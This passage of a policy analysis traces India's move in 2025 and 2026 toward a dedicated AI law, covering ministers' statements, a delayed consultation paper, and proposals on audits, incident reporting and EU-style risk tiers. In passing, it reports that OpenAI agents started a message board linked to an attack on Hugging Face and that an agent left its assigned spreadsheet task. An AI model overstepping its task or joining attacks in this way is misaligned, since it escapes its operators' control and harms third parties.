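A bill might not reach Parliament. The government presented the Digital India Act in 2023 as a replacement for the Information Technology Act, but it was still stalled in December 2025, according to *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (Singh, 2025). The government could act faster through an ordinance while Parliament is not sitting. But an ordinance lapses six weeks after Parliament returns unless an Act replaces it, so it is poorly suited to setting up an institution that needs years to recruit testers.

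An Act also wouldn't solve the problem of enforcement abroad. The IT secretary, S. Krishnan, described a similar difficulty with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide users' locations. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that India has a registration system for VPN providers, but many serve Indian users from other countries without registering. Krishnan reported more success with three Chinese apps that people had misused to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. The government had asked Google and Apple to remove the apps from their stores. India can put pressure on app stores, cloud companies and banks because they do business there, but a model that somebody has already downloaded doesn't depend on any of them.

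### How the government's position changed

In mid-December 2025 Krishnan said a separate AI law was unlikely at that stage. On 19 December the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of Parliament the same thing. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), he said the guidelines relied on existing laws and introduced no statutory independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies.

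By June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had told PTI that India's information technology law long predated the rise of AI and that the country might need a new framework. He was already discussing it with industry. On 3 July Krishnan went further, saying "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He said his ministry could prepare a draft, but he could not say when a law would appear.

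The shift therefore began before the September articles. Krishnan spoke five days before OpenAI's agents started the message board that led to the Hugging Face attack, and 13 days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the attack can't have started the shift either, though it may have made the government more willing to commit itself later. Krishnan attributed the change to new threats from AI, saying that new rules under existing laws had been enough for early concerns such as deepfakes. He was speaking at a cybersecurity event, three weeks after Indian users lost access to Anthropic's latest models, so he may have had both cyberattacks and dependence on foreign suppliers in mind.

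Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman had warned of AI-driven cyberattacks, fraud and election interference in remarks that Chatterjee cited on 20 September. The next day, IT ministry officials said India had no reason to slow its AI work. The two positions are compatible, since a country can build AI quickly and still regulate its use. Sitharaman's ministry doesn't lead AI policy, so her warning matters mainly because it shows concern outside the IT ministry.

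On 8 October Vaishnaw said India needed a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports that on 23 October he repeated the promise but said only that he expected the paper in the "coming weeks". He also thought the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law.

EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasts these remarks with the government's position in December 2025 and notes that Vaishnaw didn't explain what had prompted the change. The government's position did change, but most of the shift had happened by July.

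### What the consultation paper would cover

Vaishnaw said the paper would focus on safety in the use of AI. He also listed deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders, skills training and making sure no section of society is left behind. He wants a "techno-legal" approach, in which technical tools support the law, because he thinks law alone can't regulate AI.

Vaishnaw's list is wider and vaguer than what the September writers asked for. It includes rules on deepfakes and a skills programme, which Ravindran and Joshi didn't ask for, but not independent testing, tiered access or mandatory incident reporting. Its "safety" and "cybersecurity" headings could cover all three, or the ministry could use them to repeat general principles from 2025. Deepfakes are the area where India has already made the most new rules, so a paper that concentrated on them would not address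 the larger gaps.

Vaishnaw's statement that industry must take "primary responsibility" is especially ambiguous. It could mean that companies pay when their agents cause harm, which is close to Chatterjee's call for accountability. It could also mean that companies write and police their own standards, which Padmanabhuni thinks is too weak. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* reports that Vaishnaw expects technology companies to prevent harm, but not what would happen to a company that failed to do so. The ministry could make the consultation much more useful by asking directly who should pay for harm and who should check that companies meet the standards.

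His remarks on 23 October came closer to the September debate. He said human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses, and urged the countries with the strongest AI sectors to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. Shared principles would help Indian testers compare their results with those from other countries, but the testers would still need access to the models.

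### The delay

The paper was four weeks overdue on 6 December, when the Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper linked the timing to global concerns about AI and encryption.

If encryption is the concern, MeitY may have good reason to revise a section on cybersecurity, but less reason to hold back the whole paper, because there will always be another development to consider. A consultation paper asks for views and doesn't have to be final. Questions about who should report an incident, or who should compensate a patient whose records an agent has deleted, don't depend much on which model is newest. The ministry could publish those questions now and add a supplement on encryption later.

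The delay would matter less if the government used the faster routes in the meantime. CERT-In can update its list of reportable incidents without the paper, and the RBI has already set expectations for banks on its own.

### Competing advice on a new law

The Hindustan Times opinion article of 18 September proposes a law centred on continuous audits with full access to AI systems. Only an Act could require such audits across the economy. CERT-In's powers are limited to cybersecurity, and banks can demand only what their contracts allow.

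If a law required full audits from the start, companies would probably hire the same few American firms, and some buyers would treat the certificates as proof of safety. Parliament could instead start with tests that need only ordinary access, and require training records and internal logs when those tests or an incident reveal a serious fault.

In October, PTI quoted experts who advised India to write its own safety framework instead of copying an American pact. Their advice is convincing for the content of tests, but less so for incident reports. Attacks by AI agents cross borders, and a developer could warn India sooner if it could send the same basic form to California, Australia and CERT-In. India could accept a common form and still set a much lower threshold for reporting than California's.

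Jeet Pattanaik's broader proposal is an Act modelled on the European Union's risk-based law, which bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on high-risk ones and leaves most others lightly regulated. The European list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits, so it covers much of what Mangalwedhe would regulate.

A list of high-risk uses can miss an agent that leaves its assigned task, though. OpenAI's agent in May was trying to fill in a spreadsheet, which nobody would classify as a high-risk use. The European law partly deals with this through separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. An Indian version would need similar duties, and stricter ones for agents that hold passwords with broad access or act without approval, whatever their assigned task. Mali's idea of regulating agents by their autonomy would cover these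 cases better than a longer list of sectors.

Pattanaik would also hold the state to the same standard as business. This would be a change, because the data protection act lets the central government exempt its own agencies for reasons such as national security and public order. Suppose a state government uses an agent to remove dead people from its pension list, and the agent stops payments to 5,000 living people. They could already ask a court to overturn the decision, but many would be too old or poor to do so. Under an Act like Pattanaik's, the department could have to test the agent beforehand, keep paying until a person had checked each death, and report the error outside the department.

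The government would be writing these duties for itself, so they may be the first cut from a draft bill. A narrow exemption for defence and intelligence work would be easier to justify than one for whole departments. The independent regulator would also need the power to inspect ministries, including MeitY, which funds Indian AI models and would probably draft the law.
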